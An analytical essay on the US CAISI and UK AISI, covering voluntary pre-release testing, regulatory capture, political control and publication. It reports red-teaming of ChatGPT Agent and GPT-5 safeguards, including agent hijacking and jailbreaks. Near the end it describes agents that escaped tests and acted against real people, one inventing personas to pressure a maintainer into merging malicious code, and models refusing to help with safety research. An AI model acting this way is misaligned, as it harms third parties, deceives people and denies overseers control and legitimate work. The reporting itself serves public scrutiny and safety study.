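OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two projects. In one, CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user, in July 2025. Early access helped CAISI understand the system, and CAISI later attacked the released version and found two new security flaws. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the computers the agent could reach in that session and to impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

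CAISI's team first thought the flaws were useless to attackers because OpenAI's other protections would block an attack. The team then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker tricks an AI agent into following the attacker's instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

In a longer project that began in May 2025, AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes, helpful-only models and its internal policy on biological misuse. AISI could also read the reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations for danger, so it could see why a monitor had missed something. OpenAI switched off selected protections for the tests, including the system that bans suspicious accounts, and built special configurations when AISI's results suggested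 they would help.

The AISI and OpenAI teams met about once a week. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again. This produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, and to others by correcting how it enforced its policies or training its classifiers further. It also closed gaps that let harmful material enter or leave without triggering moderation.

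According to OpenAI, AISI considered the safeguards "substantially strengthened" during the project. Near the end, AISI could still find universal attacks, but developing them took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user who tried the same thing.

Nearly all of this comes from the companies. AISI's short statement confirms that it had deep access but gives no results and refers readers to the two developers' websites. Neither company published success rates before and after the repairs, which would have shown how much the work achieved. Still, their accounts include details that a company inventing a flattering story would probably have left out, such as Anthropic's need to restructure its safeguards and an attack on a released OpenAI product that worked half the time.

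The record of known vulnerabilities is especially good evidence for Araujo and colleagues' argument because a company would hesitate to give a regulator such a document, though nobody knows whether Anthropic would have refused to do so.

Anthropic has worked similarly with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after America's nuclear weapons, on a classifier to detect nuclear misuse. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* argues that such projects combine "the complementary strengths of industry and government". That seems right for nuclear weapons, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret and a company could not easily judge alone which answers were dangerous.

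### Persuasion and the threat behind it

The best-known theory of cooperative regulation supports part of this case. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite recommend combining persuasion with sanctions. They picture enforcement as a pyramid, with a wide base where most cases should be resolved. Officials begin there with discussion and appeals to a company's sense of responsibility, as *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* explains, and move up to tougher sanctions only if that fails.

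However, cooperation at the base of the regulatory pyramid depends on the sanctions at the top. In a later summary also called *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite writes that officials encourage cooperation by showing that they can escalate. In *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, he calls the ideal agency a "Benign Big Gun", which can take a gentle approach because it has a severe sanction available and, crucially, a range of lesser ones.

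A little game theory shows why. Ayres and Braithwaite (1991), in *Tripartism*, use a model of repeated dealings between a company and an agency, with conditions for cooperation taken from the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Applied to AI testing, let R be what a developer gains from each round of full cooperation. Let T be its gain the first time it holds something back, before the tester reacts, and P its gain in every later round, once the tester has reacted. If each round is worth δ times the one before, lasting cooperation pays better when

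R ÷ (1 − δ) > T + δP ÷ (1 − δ),

which rearranges to δ > (T − R) ÷ (T − P).

In this invented example, R is 3 and T is 5. If the tester's reaction cuts the developer's gain, P, to 1, the developer does better by cooperating whenever δ is above 0.5. If a weaker reaction cuts P only to 2.8, δ must be above about 0.91, so a developer that values the next round at 0.9 of this one will not cooperate. If P is 3, the reaction leaves the developer no worse off than cooperating would, so it will not cooperate however patient it is.

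All this assumes that the developer is tempted to hold back. If it values testing more than secrecy, R is larger than T and no threat is needed. This was probably true of the 2025 safeguard work, since specialists gave Anthropic and OpenAI free help with a problem the companies wanted to solve. A company would be more tempted to hold back if the government were testing whether it follows its own safety rules. Voluntary cooperation should therefore work best for testing safeguards and worst for questions that a developer doesn't want investigated.

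AISI and CAISI have almost none of the powers above the base of the pyramid. Only legislators can threaten stricter rules for companies that refuse, and that threat is only as credible as the politicians who would have to carry it out. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American body in 2025, he presented the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security", as Tom's Hardware reports. A developer could reasonably have concluded that refusing a test would not lead to a new law.

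A minister will not ask Parliament for a new law because a company offered nine days of testing instead of 20. AISI could easily say publicly, within the same week, that its access was inadequate, but the government has no official penalty to use between that announcement and an act of Parliament.

In *Tripartism*, Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the conditions that foster cooperation, such as repeated dealings and official discretion, often foster capture too. The usual remedies, such as rotating staff and limiting their discretion, make cooperation harder. They propose giving public interest groups real power in the process as a third party. They also conclude that some capture is desirable, because an agency that sympathises with a company is less tempted to punish it when it is cooperating. They say their case is purely theoretical.

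Neither testing body is known to give such groups a formal role in its dealings with developers. Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive regulation and developing economics*, suggests that governments with little capacity to enforce rules can work through networks that include campaign groups. AISI has plenty of expertise, but these groups could help it put pressure on developers. This might not work, however. A critique, *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, objects that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate how subtly interest groups exert influence, and doubts that their reforms would make regulation serve the public better.

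### Partnership in method, independence in findings

Critics can reply that a tester that helps fix a developer's product is already its partner. The American government has encouraged that view. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) describes CAISI's task as collaborating with leading American developers to "actively protect the private sector from AI security risks", and says CAISI had "assisted" those developers for the past year. OpenAI lists wider adoption of AI among the results of the joint work.

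Judging a safeguard after helping to improve it is a more specific problem. AISI found the weaknesses, met the engineers every week and attacked each new version, so when it concluded that the safeguards had become much stronger, it was partly judging its own work. Most people would be uneasy if a building inspector helped to redesign a staircase and then certified it, even if the staircase was better as a result.

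Defenders can answer that testers can work closely with a developer and still reach independent findings. Reiss (2014) makes a related point about regulators, arguing that calling a close relationship with industry "capture" condemns it from the start and hides its possible benefits, including what officials learn from companies. On the defenders' view, AISI can share a chat channel with OpenAI's engineers as long as it decides what counts as a failure and is free to report failures to ministers and the public.

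In a safeguard test, friendly relations with the developer cannot change whether an attack gets a dangerous answer out of the model. Close contact may make the finding worse for the developer, because testers who understand the defences find more ways through them. It is much easier to soften the wording of a summary or a judgement about whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

AISI has also published an unwelcome finding about a company it had worked with closely. In 2026, according to IT Pro, it reported "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Anthropic's Mythos 5. This is some evidence that the partnership had not silenced AISI. But Anthropic had already admitted that its agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems, so AISI was adding to bad news already public. The evidence would be stronger if AISI had embarrassed a developer by reporting something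 only AISI knew.

CAISI is harder to defend in this way because it no longer publishes its assessments. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. CAISI may still be giving officials blunt advice in private, but outsiders cannot check. The administration, not developers, stopped publication, but the argument now has little visible support in the American case.

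AISI could partly address the objection by giving the final test of a repaired safeguard to staff who did not work on the repair. Neither company mentions such a separation in its account. The second team would lack some of the expertise that the first had built up, and in a small field it would probably know the same engineers.

Araujo and colleagues also raise the concern that a good voluntary relationship may reduce political support for regulation, which separate teams would not help with. Each successful repair makes a law seem less necessary. If developers cooperate partly because they fear a law, successful cooperation could gradually remove one of their reasons to continue.

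## The case that governments change the mission, not developers

On one view, the government that runs a testing body affects it more than developers do, though critics and defenders of voluntary access both concentrate on developers. OpenAI can refuse to give CAISI a model, but it cannot rename CAISI, remove its director or order it to stop publishing. The US government had done all three by the summer of 2026.

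If political control explains changes in CAISI's mission better than developers' influence does, the mission should have changed when a new president took office or when officials gained or lost power, not when a developer was unhappy about a test. Some changes should also have gone against developers' wishes. Those would be the most useful evidence, because either officials or developers could have caused a change that pleased both.

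### From AI safety to industry's contact point

The US Department of Commerce announced its plans for the original institute in November 2023, in *At the Direction of President Biden, Department of Commerce to Establish U.S* (2023). Nineteen months later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the renamed body a different list of tasks, in the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).

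| | November 2023 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Lead the government's work on AI safety and trust, particularly by evaluating the most advanced models | "Evaluate and enhance" American innovation in commercial AI while keeping it secure |
| Risks | Emerging risks and "known impacts"; also standards for authenticating AI-generated content | "Demonstrable risks", such as those from cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons |
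| Industry | One partner among several, with academics, civil society and other parts of government | CAISI is its "primary point of contact" in government and helps it develop voluntary standards |
| Rivals' models | No specific task | Look for security flaws, hidden behaviour and foreign influence |
| Work abroad | Coordinate with similar institutes in allied countries | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments |

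People disagreed at the time about how much had changed. Writing for an advocacy group, MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities, not semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risks and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness.

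The testing supports MacKenzie, because CAISI kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its staff were examining ChatGPT Agent a month after Lutnick's statement. The work abroad supports Carvao, because a body that opposes foreign rules on behalf of American companies has a reason to be careful about what it publishes on their products. If CAISI reported that a simple trick made most American chatbots give dangerous answers about chemistry, a European regulator could cite the report in favour of the kind of rule that CAISI is supposed to resist. At first, this advocacy was a new layer on top of the testing. It would become conversion only if it began to affect the tests or the reports, and there is no clear public sign that it did.

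ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Lutnick speaking at an awards ceremony a week before the announcement. He said that people want somewhere to go to ask "Is this a safe model?", and promised that "we're not going to regulate it". AISI's scientists say that their tests cannot answer whether a model is safe. But a body that appears to answer that question is useful to a politician who wants the public to trust AI without regulating it. The pressure to lend developers credibility can therefore come from the government as well as from the developers.

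By Carpenter and Moss's test, the 2025 mission is the best evidence for capture in CAISI's history, because it plainly moved the body towards what developers would like. But there is no proof that developers helped cause the move. President Trump had already revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*, and his dislike of regulation is enough to explain the rest of the shift.

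Industry had sympathetic listeners in the White House. Trump's first AI advisers, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, had made their careers in technology investment, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. But an official with an investor's outlook may favour companies without being asked. MacKenzie also counts industry groups among the institute's supporters, which suggests that these groups wanted the government to keep a testing body.

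### The June 2026 order

The evidence for what happened in 2026 is uneven. The executive order that Trump signed in June and NIST's description of the centre are public, and the Commerce Department has confirmed that one director resigned. Most of what the public knows about who gave CAISI its instructions comes from reporters' anonymous sources, some of whom were probably involved in the contest for control of AI policy. Their accounts of events seem fairly reliable where something visible followed, such as a deleted web page, but their accounts of one another's motives deserve more doubt.

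The White House forced out one CAISI director, Collin Burns, in April. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the Commerce Department removed the announcement of CAISI's May agreements from its website within weeks, without explanation. Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal, in a story carried by the Hindustan Times, that White House officials had told CAISI to remove it. The agreements apparently survived, since Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) still listed Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI among CAISI's partners after a change of director that summer. The companies seem to have gained nothing from the deletion, because a public agreement with a government tester is good publicity.

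Trump signed the executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to design a new testing scheme. They had to consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST, but the order does not name CAISI.

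The scheme begins with a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber attacks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and they may help to choose those partners. AISI's most thorough tests take several weeks, so 30 days might be long enough for them. But 30 days is the maximum, and a developer that offered three would still comply with the order. The order also says that nothing in its section on testing authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

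The new scheme covers only cyber attacks, while CAISI also tests for help with biological and chemical weapons. The administration had therefore added a second, largely secret testing system to the existing one. The Hindustan Times reports that some officials were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A national security memo the White House published the same week mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but not CAISI.

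According to the same report, the order was a victory for National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had wanted security to count for more in model evaluations. But analysts told the newspaper that developers might have to change their release plans if security officials could judge a model risky and delay its release.

Industry's influence is easier to see in what the order leaves voluntary. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Trump was due to sign a draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns. Sacks, a venture capitalist, had already left his post as Trump's AI czar. Accounts differ on how much the order changed before Trump signed it 12 days later. BGR calls the signed order a scaled-back version of the draft, and Linklaters found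 it friendlier to industry than leaked drafts had suggested. But Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) describes the postponed draft as nearly identical.

If BGR is right, an investor's objection may have weakened the government's scrutiny of developers, which is the kind of cause the capture test requires. But that objection would not explain why CAISI lost ground to the security agencies. Sacks had warned that an overzealous testing process could slow the release of new models whoever ran it, so giving the job to the NSA would have done little to reassure him.

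### Why CAISI stopped publishing

Cairncross was among the officials who told CAISI in June to stop publishing while the government put the order into effect, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources. CAISI's reports did stop, but the White House did not confirm the instruction. Its spokeswoman said only that the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work.

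Security might justify leaving some details out of CAISI's assessments, since a full account of an attack can help criminals and the officials who took charge in June were responsible for cyber defence. But CAISI stopped issuing the assessments altogether. The stated reason for the silence has also weakened. By early August, officials had finished the testing framework that the order called for, and AP found CAISI still silent three months later. Perhaps the White House regards other parts of the order as unfinished, but it has not said so.

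The halt does not look like a favour to American developers, because it also covered reports on their Chinese competitors. In April, CAISI had evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, and NIST's news list shows that it published a summary of its findings. Lutnick had made studying rivals' models one of CAISI's tasks in 2025. An official who only wanted to protect OpenAI or Google from embarrassment could have stopped the reports on American models and continued those on Chinese models.

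A struggle between officials better explains the halt. The Hindustan Times reports that some people in the administration saw it as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over how models are evaluated. By this account, the people who ordered the halt also gained from it. While CAISI published its own results, journalists and members of Congress could learn about a model from a civilian agency. Once it stopped, they had to rely on whatever the White House and the security agencies chose to tell them.

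OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI's power and, in the same month, called for a stronger CAISI. This counts against simple capture, because a developer that wanted CAISI weak would be unlikely to do either. The company's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the centre could carry out sophisticated tests and had relationships with the leading companies.

But OpenAI was defending CAISI's power, and the report does not say that OpenAI asked for publication to resume. A developer could sincerely want a well-funded tester that finds flaws in its models and reports them only to the developer. OpenAI's lobbying is therefore good evidence that it did not cause CAISI's decline, but much weaker evidence that it wanted an independent tester.

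Developers may also gain from CAISI's silence without having asked for it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI have promoted private firms that evaluate AI companies' safety practices. AP points out that companies can limit these firms' access or stop using them. Logan Koepke of the civil rights and technology group Upturn asked what role government testing would then have. If CAISI publishes nothing, these private evaluations become more important to the public, and the developers choose who does them.

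### A secret framework and a vacant post

In early August, a White House official said that the framework for voluntary tests was complete and that talks about the next steps had begun, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House had still not published the framework. The June order required the process for measuring cyber capabilities to be classified, but not the framework that sets out how developers take part.

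The framework's text is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much notice developers must give, what happens if they withdraw halfway through a test, or who may see the results. Reuters reports that CAISI has a role in the framework but does not say what it is. The capture test cannot settle much here, because without knowing the rules, the public cannot distinguish a framework that suits developers from one that alarms them.

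CAISI also lost its second director of the year that summer. The Commerce Department confirmed that Chris Fall had resigned three months after taking over, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. The department gave no reason for the departure of Fall, who had previously worked at the Department of Energy and in the White House science office, and no date for appointing a permanent successor, the Financial Express reports. Because his departure is unexplained, it is poor evidence for any theory of who controls CAISI. The vacancy still matters, because an acting director who also has to run all of NIST is badly placed to argue with the White House about publishing a report.

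### Officials answering to the White House

On 12 October, Reuters relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The main source was an unnamed White House official, who blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited both men in the spring to help manage the centre. If that is right, the White House was involved in running CAISI well before the June order, at the invitation of the department that was supposed to be in charge.

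This may be the same change as the informal reporting two former officials described to AP in November, though moving three people is more formal than asking them to keep an office informed. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions.

The official documents show hardly any of this. NIST's page for the centre under its latest name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats Lutnick's 2025 description of it as industry's primary point of contact, with "SI" in place of "AI". Someone reading only the published mission would conclude that little had changed since 2025, but the centre had by then stopped publishing, and its senior staff were reportedly answering to people in another part of the government.

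Critics told AP that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, said that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy, and that this pushed consumer protection, privacy and civil rights into the background. Neither AP nor the critics gave an example of a finding that officials had changed.

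Others argued, plausibly, that working closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. In July, Kratsios told a congressional hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Congress had given it $10 million for the third year running, though according to Transformer, a government technology fund had lent it another $10 million to spend over two years.

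British experience suggests that closeness to political leaders need not silence a tester. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI. According to Transformer, AISI has more influence across government than CAISI has. Transformer also reports that the safety documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with its Mythos and Fable models, listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. The comparison is not quite fair, because AISI has far more money and staff. Still, CAISI's closeness to the White House harmed its independence less than the instructions it received from officials there did.

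### Washington's hold on British testing

Political control can also reach across borders. AISI is part of the British government but tests American models, and in September 2026 the White House reportedly intervened in AISI's dealings with the companies that make them.

After Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to parliament's business and trade committee that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model", as Kelly reports. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

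On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross runs, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Reuters' *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reports that Politico relied on two unnamed sources, one a senior administration official, and that neither the White House nor the companies immediately answered Reuters' questions. However, a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, so it is better supported than most of what has come out about CAISI.

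The senior American official said the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models. The official added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra fits that claim only if American agencies had finished with the model first.

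The companies could legally have ignored the request, but they had reason to take it seriously. Earlier in the year, the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A Greek summary of Politico's story, enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, describes a choice between shutting out AISI and displeasing the White House. It also quotes Anthropic's announcement of Mythos 5.1, in which the company said it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. The government's wishes are therefore a likely reason for AISI's exclusion, though Anthropic declined to comment on Politico's report.

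On 12 October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models". He credited several weeks of talks with the US government and the developers to "retain", in the British government's word, access before release, ANI reports. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, while the reported White House request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Asked about access more generally, he said he was very confident that "we will be able to test the latest generation of models", according to The Indian Express. The announcement showed that AISI had at least one important new model, but not that it had received the ones the White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back.

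Under the capture test, responsibility in this case lies fairly clearly with the American government rather than the developers. The White House acted, and its own agencies gained the first look at each model. OpenAI and Anthropic lost free help from AISI's specialists, and there is no evidence that either had asked for the restriction. British officials first took the loss of access to Mythos 5.1 as a sign of protectionism among American companies, but the later report points to the American government.

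The episode changed AISI's access but not its mission, though it could affect the mission in time. AISI now depends on the US government as well as the developers for early access. It might hesitate to publish a report that embarrassed an American company, even if the company did not mind, because the report could annoy the officials in Washington who decide when AISI gets the next model.

### Why both can switch testing off

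Voluntary access may still be partly to blame. CAISI has no statutory duty to test models or publish what it finds, and developers have no duty to let it in. A developer can therefore end CAISI's access, and a White House official can stop it from publishing, with just a letter or a phone call. Transformer adds that nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally obliged to listen to CAISI. On this argument, the events of 2026 are a warning about voluntary arrangements as much as about the Trump administration.

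If Congress had required CAISI to publish an unclassified summary of every evaluation within 90 days, Cairncross could not simply have told it to stop publishing. He would have had to ask Congress to change the law, or defend to its committees a claim that the summaries could not be written without revealing secrets. Without such a requirement, CAISI had no legal duty to resume its reports when members of Congress asked about them in August.

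A law would have helped less with the rest. The president could still have left the director's post empty or moved senior staff to the White House, and Congress could still have kept the budget at $10 million. The bills to write CAISI into law would close off only some of the ways a government can weaken a testing body.

Political control and developers' influence can also reinforce each other. A developer that dislikes a report does not have to threaten to withdraw CAISI's access if it can persuade an official to stop the report. The dispute over Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in the summer of 2026 shows how this might happen. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on the models, and CAISI seems to have tested at least one of them days before it went offline. But Transformer reports that CAISI's evaluations had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a contest among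 people the president listens to, including cabinet members, Sacks and several business leaders.

In that contest, company executives could speak to the decision-makers, while CAISI's scientists could only brief them. Moving the centre closer to the White House may give its scientists a better hearing, but it also puts them under officials whom the same executives can lobby. If one of those officials softened a finding to please a company, the public would be unlikely to find out. Before June 2026, outsiders could at least check CAISI's reports on different companies' models for signs of favouritism, but CAISI has published none since.

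## Whether fear of losing access affects testing and publication

CAISI's silence since June 2026 is weak evidence about developers' influence, because officials ordered it. AISI is a better test of whether fear of losing access makes a tester cautious, because it depends on much the same companies and has kept publishing. If fear does have this effect, developers should be able to refuse access without much harm to themselves, and AISI should write more gently about companies it cannot risk offending.

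### When developers held models back

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, 11 countries and the leading developers, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to "collaborate on safety evaluations", as AISI put it in May 2024. That wording does not include a promise to hand over unreleased models, though many people took it that way.

In April 2024, Politico reported, citing four people close to the matter, that OpenAI and Meta were about to launch new models and had not given AISI early access. Anthropic had launched its latest models in March without letting AISI test them first. Its co-founder Jack Clark called testing before release "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, complained about companies "jumping through hoops" in every country and said that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

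AISI had some access by then, since it said in May that it had tested one frontier model before release, though it did not name the model. It also wrote of "real engagement from the leading companies" and promised to share more "in due course", but did not say which companies had refused. Perhaps it kept quiet because it was still negotiating with those companies, which is how critics expect fear of losing access to affect publication.

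The refusals led to an embarrassing news story for the developers. Anthropic gave AISI its next model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before launching it that June. In August, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the American institute. Two years later, Meta was still not among the five developers with announced CAISI agreements.

The argument over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was about timing. In May 2024, Google and other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, promising among other things to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders were involved in assessing their models' risks. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish a summary of its safety tests until weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments.

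Google replied that AISI was one of the outside bodies that had checked the model. Google's critics objected that AISI had received the model only after its public release. Both could be right, because the commitments set no date for giving a model to AISI. Google got some bad publicity but no penalty. AISI knew when it had received the model but does not appear to have settled the argument publicly.

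Early access had become routine by the summer of 2026. In June, a government minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations that had Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). On 3 August, Narayan, the AI minister, told Sandle of Reuters that AISI had early access to almost every frontier model developed by Western companies. He added that the government would look at regulation if the voluntary system stopped protecting the public.

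Four weeks later, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. IT Pro reports that this was the first time the company had left AISI out, but Politico's story shows that it had also done so in March 2024. No public agreement required Anthropic to supply this model. De Zoete confirmed the refusal in a letter to MPs, but made it sound less like a snub by pointing out that other foreign bodies had also been left out.

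The decision brought Anthropic unwelcome attention. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported it as part of wider concern about openness in the industry. According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised it in the House of Commons. Prime Minister Andy Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help keep the country safer. The Cabinet Office said that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public within weeks, a time when companies normally want to avoid such headlines. No official penalty followed, and Narayan's remark about regulation had evidently not been enough to obtain the model.

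### Was it a reprisal?

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 four weeks after AISI published a damaging report about Mythos 5. This is the only known case in which a developer might have punished AISI for frankness, but the reported White House request is a better explanation. AISI had also criticised an OpenAI model in the same report, and OpenAI still gave AISI access to GPT-6 Astra before the model's September release. AISI's criticism of Anthropic's model was much harsher, so the comparison is not conclusive. But Anthropic also kept investigating the incident with AISI, which it probably would not have done if it wanted to punish AISI.

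British officials feared losing access. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language retelling of a *Financial Times* story, quotes a British government source who said national security officials worried that Anthropic's refusal to give Britain access to a new model might be the start of a trend. In August, the Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent assessment of what losing access to the newest models would mean. But the officials' suspicions were about American policy, and none of them is quoted as blaming AISI's reports.

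The lack of a proven reprisal is only weak reassurance. Suppose AISI had published five frank reports and no developer had withdrawn access because of them. The true chance of losing access after each report could still be as high as 45%, because a body facing that risk would keep its access through all five reports about one time in 20. By the same standard, AISI would need about 26 frank reports without a reprisal to show that the risk was below 11%, the level at which frankness became the better policy in the earlier worked example. AISI's managers have far less experience than that, so they largely have to guess how cautious or bold to be.

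### What the two bodies publish

CEPA says AISI has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, while NIST said in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. The two figures count different things, since a body may evaluate the same model several times. Neither body is known to publish a full list of its tests, so outsiders cannot calculate what share led to detailed public reports on named models, though it is clearly small. CEPA also says that AISI publishes its findings on Inspect, which makes AISI sound more open than it is, because Inspect is software for running tests and not an archive of results.

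In its first technical results, from April 2024 tests of five public models, AISI reported that even basic jailbreaks could defeat the safeguards. But it identified the models by colour instead of name, so readers could not tell which company's safeguards had failed worst.

AISI's decision not to name the models in these tests is one of the clearest signs of deference in its record. The models were publicly available, so naming them would not have exposed an unreleased product. It would not have helped criminals much either, since basic jailbreaks were already widely known. The most innocent explanation is that the tests were new and AISI did not want people to treat trial results as a ranking. Still, the developers benefited from the anonymity while AISI was asking them for access to their next models.

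AISI soon became more willing to name the models it tested. In late 2024 it published joint reports with the American institute on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which they had both tested before release. The Claude report disclosed that testers could get round the model's safeguards in most cases, but both companies continued to cooperate.

The Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 returned to broader findings, drawing on two years of tests. DSIT, the government department then responsible for AISI, said in its announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that every system could still be bypassed. The time AISI's specialists needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. DSIT acknowledged that protection "still varies across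 companies" but did not say which companies did worst, information that would have been more useful than the average to a hospital choosing between two developers' models.

AISI has also published studies of alignment, which means whether a model reliably does what its developers intend. It tested three named Anthropic models, including a version of Claude Opus 4.5 that was not yet public, as part of an "ongoing collaboration" with the company. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues placed four models in the role of a coding assistant inside an AI company and looked for signs that they would sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage, but reported that the early Opus 4.5 and another Anthropic model, Sonnet 4.5, often refused to help with the research. Anthropic would probably have preferred a result without refusals, though refusals are much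 less embarrassing than sabotage.

In April 2026, AISI published an evaluation showing that Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses. Reuters reported that Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, said many other countries wanted to learn from AISI's work. However, a finding that a model is very capable can make the company that built it look good. Reports of broken safeguards or bad behaviour are a better test of whether AISI is afraid to offend developers.

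CAISI's record looks more lopsided. In September 2025 it published a report on the Chinese company DeepSeek with "shortcomings and risks" in the title. When its testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, while the American models tested complied with 8%. CAISI later published assessments of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

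CAISI's DeepSeek report also named American models, but mainly as a comparison in which the Chinese models did badly. It disclosed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent only after OpenAI had fixed them. It does not appear to have published a separate critical assessment of an American model between its renaming in June 2025 and the halt a year later.

This pattern fits resource dependence theory, but Lutnick's instruction to examine rivals' models could also explain it. Or the DeepSeek models may have been easier to misuse. CAISI's reports alone cannot show how much each factor mattered.

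### Nineteen unsanctioned actions

AISI's *Incident Report* of 4 August 2026 is harder to reconcile with the idea that AISI tests timidly. According to the report, AISI staff were comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where AI agents look for a protected piece of data. They ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. They gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most that each model could do.

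On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems. In 10 of the runs, agents had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure a volunteer into approving it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but said that several attempts had nearly succeeded.

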